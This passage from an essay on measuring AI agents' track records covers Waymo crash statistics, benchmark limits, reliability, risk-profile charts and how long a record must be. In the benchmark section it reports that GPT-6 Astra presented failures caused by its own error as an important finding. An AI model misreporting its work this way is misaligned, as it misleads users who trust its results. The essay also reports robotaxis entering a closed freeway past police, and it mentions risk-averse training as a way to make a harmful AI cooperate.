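| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Over the full distance, these rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate is lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but its percentage reduction relative to human drivers is smaller in Phoenix because people there crash much less often. A table with only the percentage reductions would make the cars appear to drive better in San Francisco.

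Results also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which account for nearly half of its injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not show how often another driver hit the Waymo car.

Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day, because the data on human driving are yearly averages. Its human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether more robotaxis would reduce injuries, but a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take one would want a stricter benchmark. An insurance study that Waymo describes, covering 25 million miles, partly addresses this by also comparing Waymo with newer human-driven vehicles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for human-driven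 vehicles overall and 90% lower than those for newer ones.

Anyone can check much of this work, because Waymo publishes the underlying data along with the crash report numbers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four areas, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's table shows 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both results may be correct.

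Waymo's crash figures measure the safety of the whole service, including the staff its cars sometimes contact for help in unusual situations. They do not show how often the cars contact staff, which is a notable gap in the record of an agent that can get human help.

### The freeway closure

In November 2026 several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Fortune (2026) reports these events in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*.

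Passengers could not have foreseen this from the 82% figure, because it excludes freeways and its data end in June. Even an up-to-date figure that included freeways would not have covered the incident, because it would count only crashes that injure someone, not driving past a police roadblock without hitting anyone.

Several cars also made the same kind of mistake, which is a danger whenever cars share the same software. A fuller report would count serious rule violations, such as entering closed roads and obstructing emergency workers, as well as injuries. It would also state prominently which conditions the main figure leaves out. Waymo's record is also limited to urban roads that the company mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

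### California's disengagement reports

In the mid-2010s, California's Department of Motor Vehicles began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system fails or when a test driver has to take over for safety. The public soon began to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219 miles. Baidu's lower rate is weak evidence that it had the better system, because it had driven less than a tenth as far as Waymo and the rates don't account for where either company tested its cars.

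A disengagement is also a poor measure of harm. A cautious test driver who takes over early makes the street safer but adds a disengagement to the record. A company can improve its figure by testing on easy roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waymo's crash comparison is less exposed to this problem because neither the company nor a test driver decides whether an airbag goes off.

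Human takeovers are still worth counting because they show, for an AI travel agent, how much of the work staff or the user still has to do. They make a useful second column, as long as readers don't assume that an agent with few takeovers is safe.

### Why test scores are not track records

A comparative chart should leave out test scores, although developers already publish many of them. A test score describes what an agent did on tasks prepared for it, so it is comparable to hypothetical performance, which the SEC's Marketing Rule restricts in advertisements.

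Prepared tasks are tidier than real ones. Epoch AI says that reviewers for one test of valuable work make sure each freelance project has complete instructions and materials before including it, but a real user may forget to mention that her passport is about to expire. Tests also contain mistakes. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

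As a harder check, Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as nearly two-thirds of the way to automation. The work on every task would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A user without research experience might have believed it.

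The gap between models' benchmark index scores and their performance on work tasks was wider in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on the index. An employer comparing their index scores would have had no reason to expect that 17-point difference. Epoch AI's test has a small number of tasks from a single employer, but it is much closer than the index to what a user would experience.

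The setup around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore ranks above or below Claude Fable 5.2 depending on which of Astra's scores a chart uses.

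Either setup can be reasonable. MindStudio, discussing the earlier GPT-6 Astra, notes that an adapter may reflect real use if the finished product also preserves the model's reasoning between steps. The comparison is unfair when a chart sets the adapted score beside older models' scores from less favourable conditions.

OpenAI faced the opposite difficulty when it compared how often models cause unintended harm. To make the comparison fairer to competitors, it ran every model on a generic setup, without the extra protections that OpenAI's own users normally have. The results therefore did not describe the product those users get. A track record avoids this trade-off because it covers whatever combination of model, tools and safeguards the user had at the time.

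### Reliability over repeated runs

A single average can also conceal how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of attempts. One always completes nine kinds of task out of ten and always fails at the tenth. The other has a 90% chance of success each time, whatever the task. A user who gives each agent the same randomly chosen task eight times will see eight successes from the consistent agent with a probability of 90%. For the erratic agent, the probability is:

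0.9⁸ = 43%

The consistent agent is easier to live with, because its user soon learns which task to do herself.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced such a measure in *τ-bench*, which tests how agents deal with simulated customers. The measure is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. The best agents at the time completed fewer than half the tasks on average, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight attempts.

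*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Its measures of reliability covered consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability and safety.

Long tasks make the problem worse. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of success and any failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time. Sehwag, a researcher quoted in HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, similarly observes that the agents could complete parts of their tasks but mostly could not complete whole tasks reliably.

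In ordinary use, an agent rarely repeats exactly the same task, because few people book the same trip eight times. Weekly grocery orders and monthly expense reports come close, and a developer could publish how many users had no failures over a year of such tasks. For other work, repeated tests before release would usefully supplement the track record, as long as the report labels them as tests.

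### What developers disclose now

Current disclosures for agents contain little of this. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covers 30 agents and uses information available up to the end of 2025. Its researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers. The University of Cambridge gives these counts:

| Disclosure | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
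| A safety and evaluation document about the agent itself | 4 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| Data from third-party testing | 7 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 5 |

The four agents with their own safety documents are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Many other developers publish information about the underlying language model but not the agent built on it. Leon Staufer, who led the update, objects that important behaviour comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. Test results for the model alone would not show, for example, that a travel-booking agent forgets a user's dates halfway through a booking.

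The gaps are largest for the agents most like those Clatterbuck and colleagues had in mind. Browser agents, which can fill in forms and make purchases, lacked public information in 64% of the index's safety-related fields, compared with 43% for chat agents. Developers disclosed much more about what their agents can do.

Even a full set of safety disclosures would not amount to a track record. The safety-related fields cover things like guardrails, testing and bug bounties (rewards for finding security flaws). Only the record of known incidents covers what happened after release, and it lists failures without counting the tasks that went well. A developer would also have to publish how many requests the agent received before anyone could calculate an incident rate.

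## Comparing agents with different risk profiles in one chart

If developers count the same outcomes in the same way, they can compare cautious and bold agents in one chart. The Schwab table that Clatterbuck and colleagues use as their template shows three investment portfolios side by side in this way.

### The Schwab table

| Portfolio | Stocks / bonds / cash | Return per year | Volatility | Maximum loss | Final value of $10,000 |
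|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% / 50% / 20% | 8.1% | 9.1% | −14.0% | $389,519 |
| Moderate | 60% / 30% / 10% | 9.4% | 15.6% | −32.3% | $676,126 |
| Aggressive | 80% / 15% / 5% | 10.0% | 20.5% | −44.4% | $892,028 |

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, scaled to one year. The aggressive portfolio returned 1.9 percentage points a year more than the conservative one, enough to more than double the final sum. But its volatility was more than twice as high, and its maximum loss was more than three times as large. Maximum loss usually means the largest fall from a peak to a later low. A 44.4% fall turns $10,000 into $5,560, and the investor needs an 80% gain to recover. After a 14.0% fall, she needs a gain of about 16%.

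Schwab calculated these hypothetical results from stock, bond and Treasury bill indexes, which nobody can buy directly, and left out taxes and fees. A fee of one percentage point a year would have cut the conservative portfolio's final value to about $251,000. The heading gives the period as 1970 to 2014, but a note gives the end of the data as December 2016. The note is right, because $10,000 growing at 8.1% a year reaches about $333,000 in 45 years and $389,000 in 47.

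The May 2026 version of Schwab's *How to Determine Your Risk Tolerance Level* (2026), the web page that Clatterbuck and colleagues cited, does not include the table. Another Schwab article, *Is It Time to Reassess Your Risk Tolerance?* (Williams, 2024), makes a similar comparison, giving the best and worst years of five hypothetical portfolios from 1970 to September 2024. The portfolio with 60% in stocks lost 20.9% in its worst year and the one with 80% lost 29.5%, compared with 32.3% and 44.4% in the older table. The two sets of portfolios hold slightly different investments, but most of the difference probably comes from the definition of a loss, since a long fall can spread over two calendar years. Two equally risky agents would look quite different if one developer reported its agent's worst year and another reported the maximum loss.

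Williams's article also shows why a chart should include some figures that readers can check against each other. It gives the final value of the "moderately conservative" portfolio as $87,662, less than the conservative portfolio's $427,537 despite a higher return. At the stated 8.4% a year, the value would be about $828,000, so the figure is probably missing a digit. A reader can catch the mistake because the article gives both the return and the final value.

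### Three travel assistants

People face the same kind of trade-off when they travel. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe Pat and Matt, who hate waiting in airports equally and hate missing flights equally. But Pat arrives three hours before her flight and Matt one hour before his. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest reporting missed flights, average time spent in airports and the distribution of expenses for each travel assistant on their menu.

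The chart below applies this idea to three assistants. All the figures are invented. The costs assume an hour of the traveller's time at the airport is worth $30.

| Assistant | Flights missed | Time at airport | Average cost if a missed flight costs $600 | Average cost if a missed flight costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5% | 3 hours | $93.00 | $105.00 |
| Moderate | 2% | 2 hours | $72.00 | $120.00 |
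| Risk-neutral | 4% | 1.25 hours | $61.50 | $157.50 |

If h is the number of hours at the airport, p is the chance of missing the flight and L is the cost of missing it, the average cost of a trip is:

30h + pL

For the moderate assistant and a $600 loss, the average cost is 30 × 2 + 0.02 × 600 = $72. At $600, the risk-neutral assistant is the cheapest on average and the cautious one is the most expensive. At $3,000, which might be the cost of missing a cruise or a job interview, the order reverses.

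The moderate assistant is cheapest when a missed flight costs between $1,125 and $2,000. Below that range the risk-neutral assistant is cheapest, and above it the cautious one is. These thresholds depend on the value of time, and would be twice as high for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour.

A developer that combined everything into a single score would have to pick one value for L and one for an hour of the traveller's time. The ranking would be wrong for many users, and they would have no way to tell. The chart therefore has to show the outcomes themselves. It can also give costs for one or two typical travellers, much as the retirement chart gives fees in dollars on a $1,000 investment.

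The labels have the same weakness as a score. A risk-neutral traveller wants the lowest average cost, so she should pick the "cautious" assistant if missing her flight would cost her $3,000. The "risk-neutral" label is accurate only for travellers who would lose less than $1,125.

Small percentages are also hard to picture, so most people would probably find the risk over ten flights easier to use than the single-flight figures of 0.5%, 2% and 4%. If each flight is independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one in ten is about 5% with the cautious assistant, 18% with the moderate one and 34% with the risk-neutral one.

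### Measuring spread and severe losses

An average cost leaves out how much the cost varies. The standard deviation measures the typical distance of results from their average. If airport time is fixed, all the variation in the example comes from missed flights, and the standard deviation is:

L × √(p(1 − p))

The worst-5% average is the average cost of the most expensive 5% of trips. Finance researchers call this conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the moderate assistant, 2% of trips involve a missed flight, so missed flights make up two-fifths of the worst 5%. Those trips cost $660 each, including airport time, and the rest of the worst 5% cost $60 each, so the average is $300.

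The third measure is the maximum loss, which for a single trip is simply the cost of the worst one.

| Assistant, with a $600 missed flight | Standard deviation | Worst-5% average | Most expensive trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $42 | $150.00 | $690.00 |
| Moderate | $84 | $300.00 | $660.00 |
| Risk-neutral | $118 | $517.50 | $637.50 |

The cautious assistant ranks as the safest by standard deviation and by the worst-5% average. It ranks as the most dangerous by maximum loss, because a traveller who waits three hours and still misses her flight has lost more than one who waited 75 minutes. Maximum loss suits a portfolio, where losses build up over months, but it summarises thousands of separate bookings poorly.

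Very rare disasters need more care. Suppose that, for each of two agents, one trip in 10,000 goes badly enough to cost the traveller $20,000. If one agent has handled 1,000 trips, its developer has only about a 10% chance of having recorded such a disaster. If the other has handled 100,000, its developer has almost certainly recorded one. Comparing maximum losses would therefore favour the agent with the shorter record.

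The standard deviation reflects rare disasters but does not distinguish them from smaller, more common failures. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $20,000 and a one-in-100 chance of losing $2,000 both have a standard deviation of about $200. The standard deviation also counts an unexpectedly cheap trip as risk.

For rare and severe failures, the average over the worst cases is the best of the three measures, as long as it covers a small enough share of cases. In the example, the $20,000 disaster would raise the moderate assistant's average over the worst 5% of trips only from $300 to about $340, but it would raise the average over the worst 0.1% from $660 to about $2,600. The developer should give the 0.1% average next to a count of severe failures, because it covers only ten of the 10,000 trips.

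### Adding fees and a benchmark

The full chart below adds a $5 fee per trip for each assistant. It also adds a benchmark, the rule of arriving two hours before every flight, which has no fee. In this invented example, people who follow the rule miss 2.5% of their flights because they do not allow for traffic or long security queues.

| | Flights missed | Time at airport | Fee | Average cost, $600 loss | Worst-5% average, $600 loss | Average cost, $3,000 loss |
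|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5% | 3 hours | $5 | $98.00 | $155.00 | $110.00 |
| Moderate | 2% | 2 hours | $5 | $77.00 | $305.00 | $125.00 |
| Risk-neutral | 4% | 1.25 hours | $5 | $66.50 | $522.50 | $162.50 |
| **Two-hour rule** | 2.5% | 2 hours | $0 | $75.00 | $360.00 | $135.00 |

The moderate assistant misses fewer flights than the rule for the same time at the airport. If a missed flight costs $600, this saves only $3 a trip before the fee, so the average traveller would be $2 better off following the rule herself. If a missed flight costs $3,000, the assistant saves her $10 a trip after its fee. A traveller who mainly wants to avoid bad trips might pay for the assistant in either case, since its worst-5% average is $55 lower.

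### Whether a label predicts an agent's behaviour

A new agent has no record, so its first users have to rely on its label. Researchers have tested whether the language models inside agents have risk attitudes stable enough for a label to mean much.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* separates how dangerous a model thinks a situation is from how boldly it acts given that belief. Simpler tests mix the two. A drone pilot who misjudges the wind and one who enjoys danger may fly the same route, but they need different corrections. In each of three tasks, the models rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the models' actions into five levels of boldness.

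Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in drone navigation, medical triage and investing. Grok 4 was the least cautious in drone navigation but the most cautious in the other two tasks. The reported perfect agreement between the rankings excludes Grok 4. With all six models, the correlation between the drone ranking and either of the other rankings was 0.33, which could easily be due to chance.

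How strongly a model reacted to rising danger also varied from task to task. A user who knows that an agent is generally cautious would still not know how quickly it backs off as conditions get worse. The models covered a narrower range of attitudes to risk than the 100 people who did the same tasks. A developer that offered users a choice of existing models might therefore have none that suit very cautious or very bold users.

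Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of investments described only by expected return and standard deviation. They estimated each model's caution by assuming that it values an investment at:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and a higher β means more risk aversion. Every model's estimated β was positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B).

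This range is wide enough to change what an agent buys. An agent might be choosing between one investment with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and another with an 8% return and a 25% standard deviation. With Qwen's β, the two score 4.6 and 5.9, so the agent would pick the riskier one. With Ministral's β, they score 3.6 and 0.1, so it would pick the safer one. Two savers who gave the same vague instruction to agents built on these models could end up with very different portfolios.

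The models were less consistent when details that should not matter changed. When both investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. These effects are most likely to change a decision when the options are close. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first, so agents that reason before answering may do better.

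Different tests can also support different labels for the same model. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small models a 13-question form that financial planners use to assess clients. All six scored "average", including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had the second-highest risk aversion among Buchanan and Foster's twelve models. The form compares a model with people, while Buchanan and Foster compare it with other models, so a developer could truthfully call the same model "average" or "cautious".

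Results also vary with the language and the model version. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) finds that two older OpenAI models were generally more risk averse than human respondents in lottery choices, and that switching between English and Chinese changed their answers. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) used a questionnaire and classified GPT as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. Most of the newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk neutral. A report should therefore list the test, the language and the exact model version alongside any risk label.

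### Setting an agent's risk profile

The easiest way to build a menu of risk profiles is to give one model several sets of instructions. This at least shifts the model's risk-taking in the intended direction. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 on the questionnaire with neutral instructions, 15.9 with cautious ones and 44.6 with aggressive ones.

The amount of risk an agent takes is much harder to control through instructions. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents normally switched to a gamble once its prize reached about 125 tokens. Instructions to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. A developer trying to write a slightly bolder profile could easily produce a reckless one. Steering, which directly adjusts the activity inside the model, produced smoother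 changes. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also finds steering smoother, and adds that instructions to be risk averse activate unrelated concepts, which can distort the model's economic reasoning.

Wang and colleagues put up to 40 sample choices in the instructions, but the model's later choices came no closer to the target risk attitude. Training on such choices worked far better. With the better of two training methods, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched about 92% of the choices of a moderately risk-averse target. The highest possible score was about 94%, because the target sometimes chose at random.

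The new attitude to risk applied mostly to finance. When Wang and colleagues gave the trained models a questionnaire about several parts of life, the models' answers differed most on financial risks and much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life. A developer that trained an agent on lotteries and sold it as cautious in every area would be promising too much.

Buchanan and Foster also trained a model toward a chosen attitude. Their targets for β were 0.0001 and 0.0045, and the trained versions had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on pairs of investments they had not seen before. These values are close to the targets, but the new pairs had the same format as the ones in training.

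Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether a trained attitude carries over to new formats. They were not designing consumer products. Their hope is that an AI with harmful goals would accept a modest payment to cooperate if it disliked gambling for more. They trained four models on a written description of a cautious character, with an exact target for how much a gamble X is worth:

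CE = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

CE is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the agent considers as good as the gamble, E is the average over possible outcomes, and α is 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this α values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would take a guaranteed $40 instead. It would choose a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

The researchers then changed the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task or replacing exact probabilities with words such as "likely". The best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on examples in the original format. With the two Gemma models, the example-trained versions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution.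 All four models also became more likely to prefer short-term rewards, so training an agent to be careful can change other behaviour its users care about.

A fixed target can also mean very different things at different stakes. An agent with the same α would value an even chance of $10,000 or nothing at only about $69. That much caution would be strange in a retirement adviser, although the same α looks sensible when $100 is at stake. A chart should show how much money was at stake in its results.

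A developer may not need a separate model for each profile. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that can switch between levels of caution defined by the worst-share average. It performed almost as well as models each trained for one level. Setting the level in the model's parameters was more reliable than writing it into the instructions.

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do. *OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing AI portfolio managers, turns each label into rules that the software enforces:

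| Label | Most in one company | Most companies held | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | No set amount |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | No set amount |

If one company goes bankrupt, a conservative client can lose about 5% of her money and an aggressive client about 25%. This cap on holdings in any one company doesn't depend on how the model interprets a word, as an instruction does, but it limits only one kind of risk. If the whole stock market fell by 40%, a conservative portfolio with 90% in typical stocks would still lose about 36%, so users would need to see past losses as well as the rules.

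### Which profiles belong on the menu

Even with an accurate chart, a developer still has to decide whether to offer every risk profile on it. The extreme case is the investment agent that buys only lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a human adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into crypto, but does not have to help him do it. They give no general rule for which profiles a developer should refuse to offer.

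The lottery agent also shows how an average can mislead. Suppose 100,000 clients each hand over $1,000, and one wins $150 million while the rest lose everything. The average result is $1,500, a gain of 50%, but the median client ends up with nothing. A chart that includes the median and the share of clients who lost money would show this risk.

Other profiles are reasonable for some people and harmful for others. Schwab distinguishes risk tolerance (how much risk someone is willing to take) from risk capacity (how much their finances allow). A bold investor who needs her money in two years has high tolerance and low capacity. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), language models that give investment advice rely almost entirely on stated tolerance and largely neglect facts such as age, income and when the client will need the money. An agent that helped users choose from the menu could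 make the same mistake, so the chart should show who each option is unsuitable for.

Developers also have to pick a default for people who never choose, and evidence from retirement plans suggests there will be many. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone deciding for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know that person's actual attitude. When deciding for a group, they should follow its most cautious reasonable member. In Buchak's example, a driver finds that the back seat belts in her carpool are broken. She needs everyone's permission to drive anyway, but she can stop to fix the belts and arrive late without permission, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

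Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this ignores the harm of missing a gain. A client whose adviser is too cautious is less likely to lose her savings but also less likely to become well off, and she can reasonably complain about that. In the Schwab table, $10,000 invested in the conservative portfolio ended up worth about $500,000 less than the same amount in the aggressive one. Assuming that losses matter much more than missed gains already takes a very risk-averse view, so the principle cannot justify caution to someone who does not share that view.

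The objection is strongest for long-term investing, where the cost of caution grows every year and the investor has time to recover from a fall. Buchak's principle is more convincing when a single failure could ruin someone and caution sacrifices little. The travel example lies between these cases. The cautious assistant costs $31.50 more per trip than the risk-neutral one if a missed flight costs $600, and $52.50 less if a missed flight costs $3,000. A developer that does not know which kind of trip a user is taking could make the moderate assistant the default and ask the user how much arriving late would cost.

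The developer's interests may also affect the default. Gamba and colleagues describe default settings as political choices about whose interests software serves. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting through, by default, ads that met certain criteria, and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. A travel company that earns commission on expensive refundable fares would have a similar reason to make its cautious assistant the default. If the chart showed what the developer earns from each option, users could better judge whether those earnings influenced the default.

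An agent's risk-taking can also harm people who never chose among the agents. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that if many risk-seeking agents enter a market at once, they could encourage speculation and drive up prices. Cautious people might then have to take risks they dislike to take part. They compare this with traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves 20 miles an hour above the speed limit, so careful drivers have to speed to keep up. An agent's record with its own users would not include these harms, however many of those users were satisfied.

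## How long a record must be, and what a model update does to it

The travel chart showed an exact rate of missed flights for each assistant. A real developer would have to estimate those rates from a limited number of trips and might replace the agent's model before it had recorded enough trips.

### Why a fund needs decades

Analysts often measure a fund manager's success with the information ratio. In its simplest form, which *The Information Ratio* recommends for investors, it is the fund's average yearly return above its benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that yearly difference. The t-statistic, which measures how hard a result is to explain by luck, is roughly:

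t = information ratio × √years

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of about 2, because a manager with no skill would end up that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. A manager with a respectable ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach 2, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. The manager in the earlier example, with an advantage of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of 5 points, has a ratio of 0.2 and would need 100 years. Even a ratio of 1 is weak evidence after a single year, since an unskilled manager would have a 17% chance of doing that well, according to Firstlinks, an Australian investment website.

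Sixteen years is also optimistic, because about half of the managers with that ratio will still be below 2 at that point. An 80% chance of passing the test requires a record of about 31 years.

The formula assumes that each period's return is independent of the last. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) gives a correction for returns that are not. The paper's formula is right, but its text states the direction of the error backwards. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, a ratio of 0.5 calculated from monthly figures takes about 23 years to reach 2, because each month adds less new information. Funds that hold slowly revalued private companies are likely to have correlated returns.

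Some analysts therefore set a minimum length for a record. In *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021), the minimum depends on the Sharpe ratio the strategy has to beat, but it is never below 30 observations, or two and a half years of monthly returns. Of the 33 indexes the paper examines, 29 had a Sharpe ratio reliably above zero, but only 9 had one reliably above 0.5.

### How many trips an agent needs

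To tell two agents' missed-flight rates apart, the number of trips needed for each agent is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For rates of 2% and 3%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

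An agent that books 100 trips a day would reach that number in 38 days, while a fund manager held to the same standard needed 31 years.

The number of trips needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. Telling apart the cautious and risk-neutral assistants in the travel chart, with rates of 0.5% and 4%, would take only about 280 trips each. Separating the moderate assistant's 2% from the two-hour rule's 2.5% would take about 13,800. A record long enough to show that one agent is much more cautious than another can therefore be far too short to show that either is better than a simple rule.

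### Agents that fail together

These figures assume that each trip succeeds or fails independently. But all copies of an agent run the same software, so when an airline redesigns its booking page, the agent may misread the page for every customer who flies with that airline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on the extreme case, in which many institutions use one model and its errors become perfectly correlated. Trips differ in routes, dates and airlines, so their failures should be only partly correlated.

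Statisticians describe this with ρ, the correlation between two trips in the same group. At 0, one failure says nothing about the others, and at 1, the whole group succeeds or fails together. If trips come in groups of m, the number of trips needed rises by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of 100 trips and a correlation of ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the 3,800 trips become about 22,700. For an agent that misses 2% of flights, this correlation means that if one trip in a group fails, any other trip in that group has a 6.9% chance of failing too.

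If each day's trips form one group, and different days are independent, the effect on an agent's record looks like this:

| Trips per day | Trips needed per agent | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,500 | 554 |
| 100 | 22,700 | 227 |
| 1,000 | 195,000 | 195 |
| 10,000 | 1,915,000 | 191 |

Going from 100 trips a day to 10,000 shortens the required record by only 36 days. A group of any size gives no more information than 1/ρ independent trips, which is 20 here. Beyond a certain group size, more customers add almost nothing, so the developer needs more days. A fault that lasted for weeks would also correlate results across days, and the record would have to be even longer.

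The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and a developer could estimate the actual value from its own logs. Part of the correlation comes from storms and strikes that affect every agent. Comparing two agents on the same days and routes removes much of that correlation, but not the correlation caused by faults in one agent's software.

Agents built on different models are also not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, which also affects tests in which one model grades another. If a developer uses a language model to decide which bookings were correct, the grader may miss the same errors the agent missed.

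### Rare disasters and untested conditions

A large developer can quickly collect the 30,000 or so trips needed for a 95% chance of recording a disaster that happens on one trip in 10,000. But for failures that depend on an unusual event, such as the sudden collapse of an airline, more trips help only if they cover a longer period. If such an event happens in one year out of five on average, a one-year record has a 20% chance of including one, and a five-year record has a 67% chance.

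A rate measured over a few weeks could mislead, because ordinary conditions vary too. In a study for OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this variation.

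A full year is a sensible minimum for a travel agent's main figures, since it includes every season. The report should list the unusual conditions that occurred during the period, so readers can see which ones the agent has never faced.

### Three ways to treat an update

Few agents stay the same for a year. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app. An agent that adopted every new model at that pace would use about 18 of them in the 227 days from the table, and about 150 in five years.

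Companies that build on other firms' models also change their agents often. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at the digital bank Nubank developed ten versions of one customer-service agent in 212 days and five versions of its successor in 22 days.

A developer could restart the record at each update, carry the old record over, or link the old and new records. In an invented example, an old version of a travel agent missed 600 flights in 30,000 trips, a rate of 2%. The new version has missed 80 in 2,000, a rate of 4%.

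| Policy | What the chart shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 4.0% from 2,000 trips | The true rate could be anywhere from about 1.9% to 6.1% |
| Carry over | 2.1% from 32,000 trips | The figure hides a doubling of missed flights |
| Link | 2.0% before the update, 4.0% after it, and both versions' results on one test | The developer must keep the old version available for testing |

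The range in the first row allows for the same correlation as before, with groups of 100 trips and ρ = 0.05. It includes the old rate of 2%, so a user who saw only the restarted record could not be sure that anything had changed.

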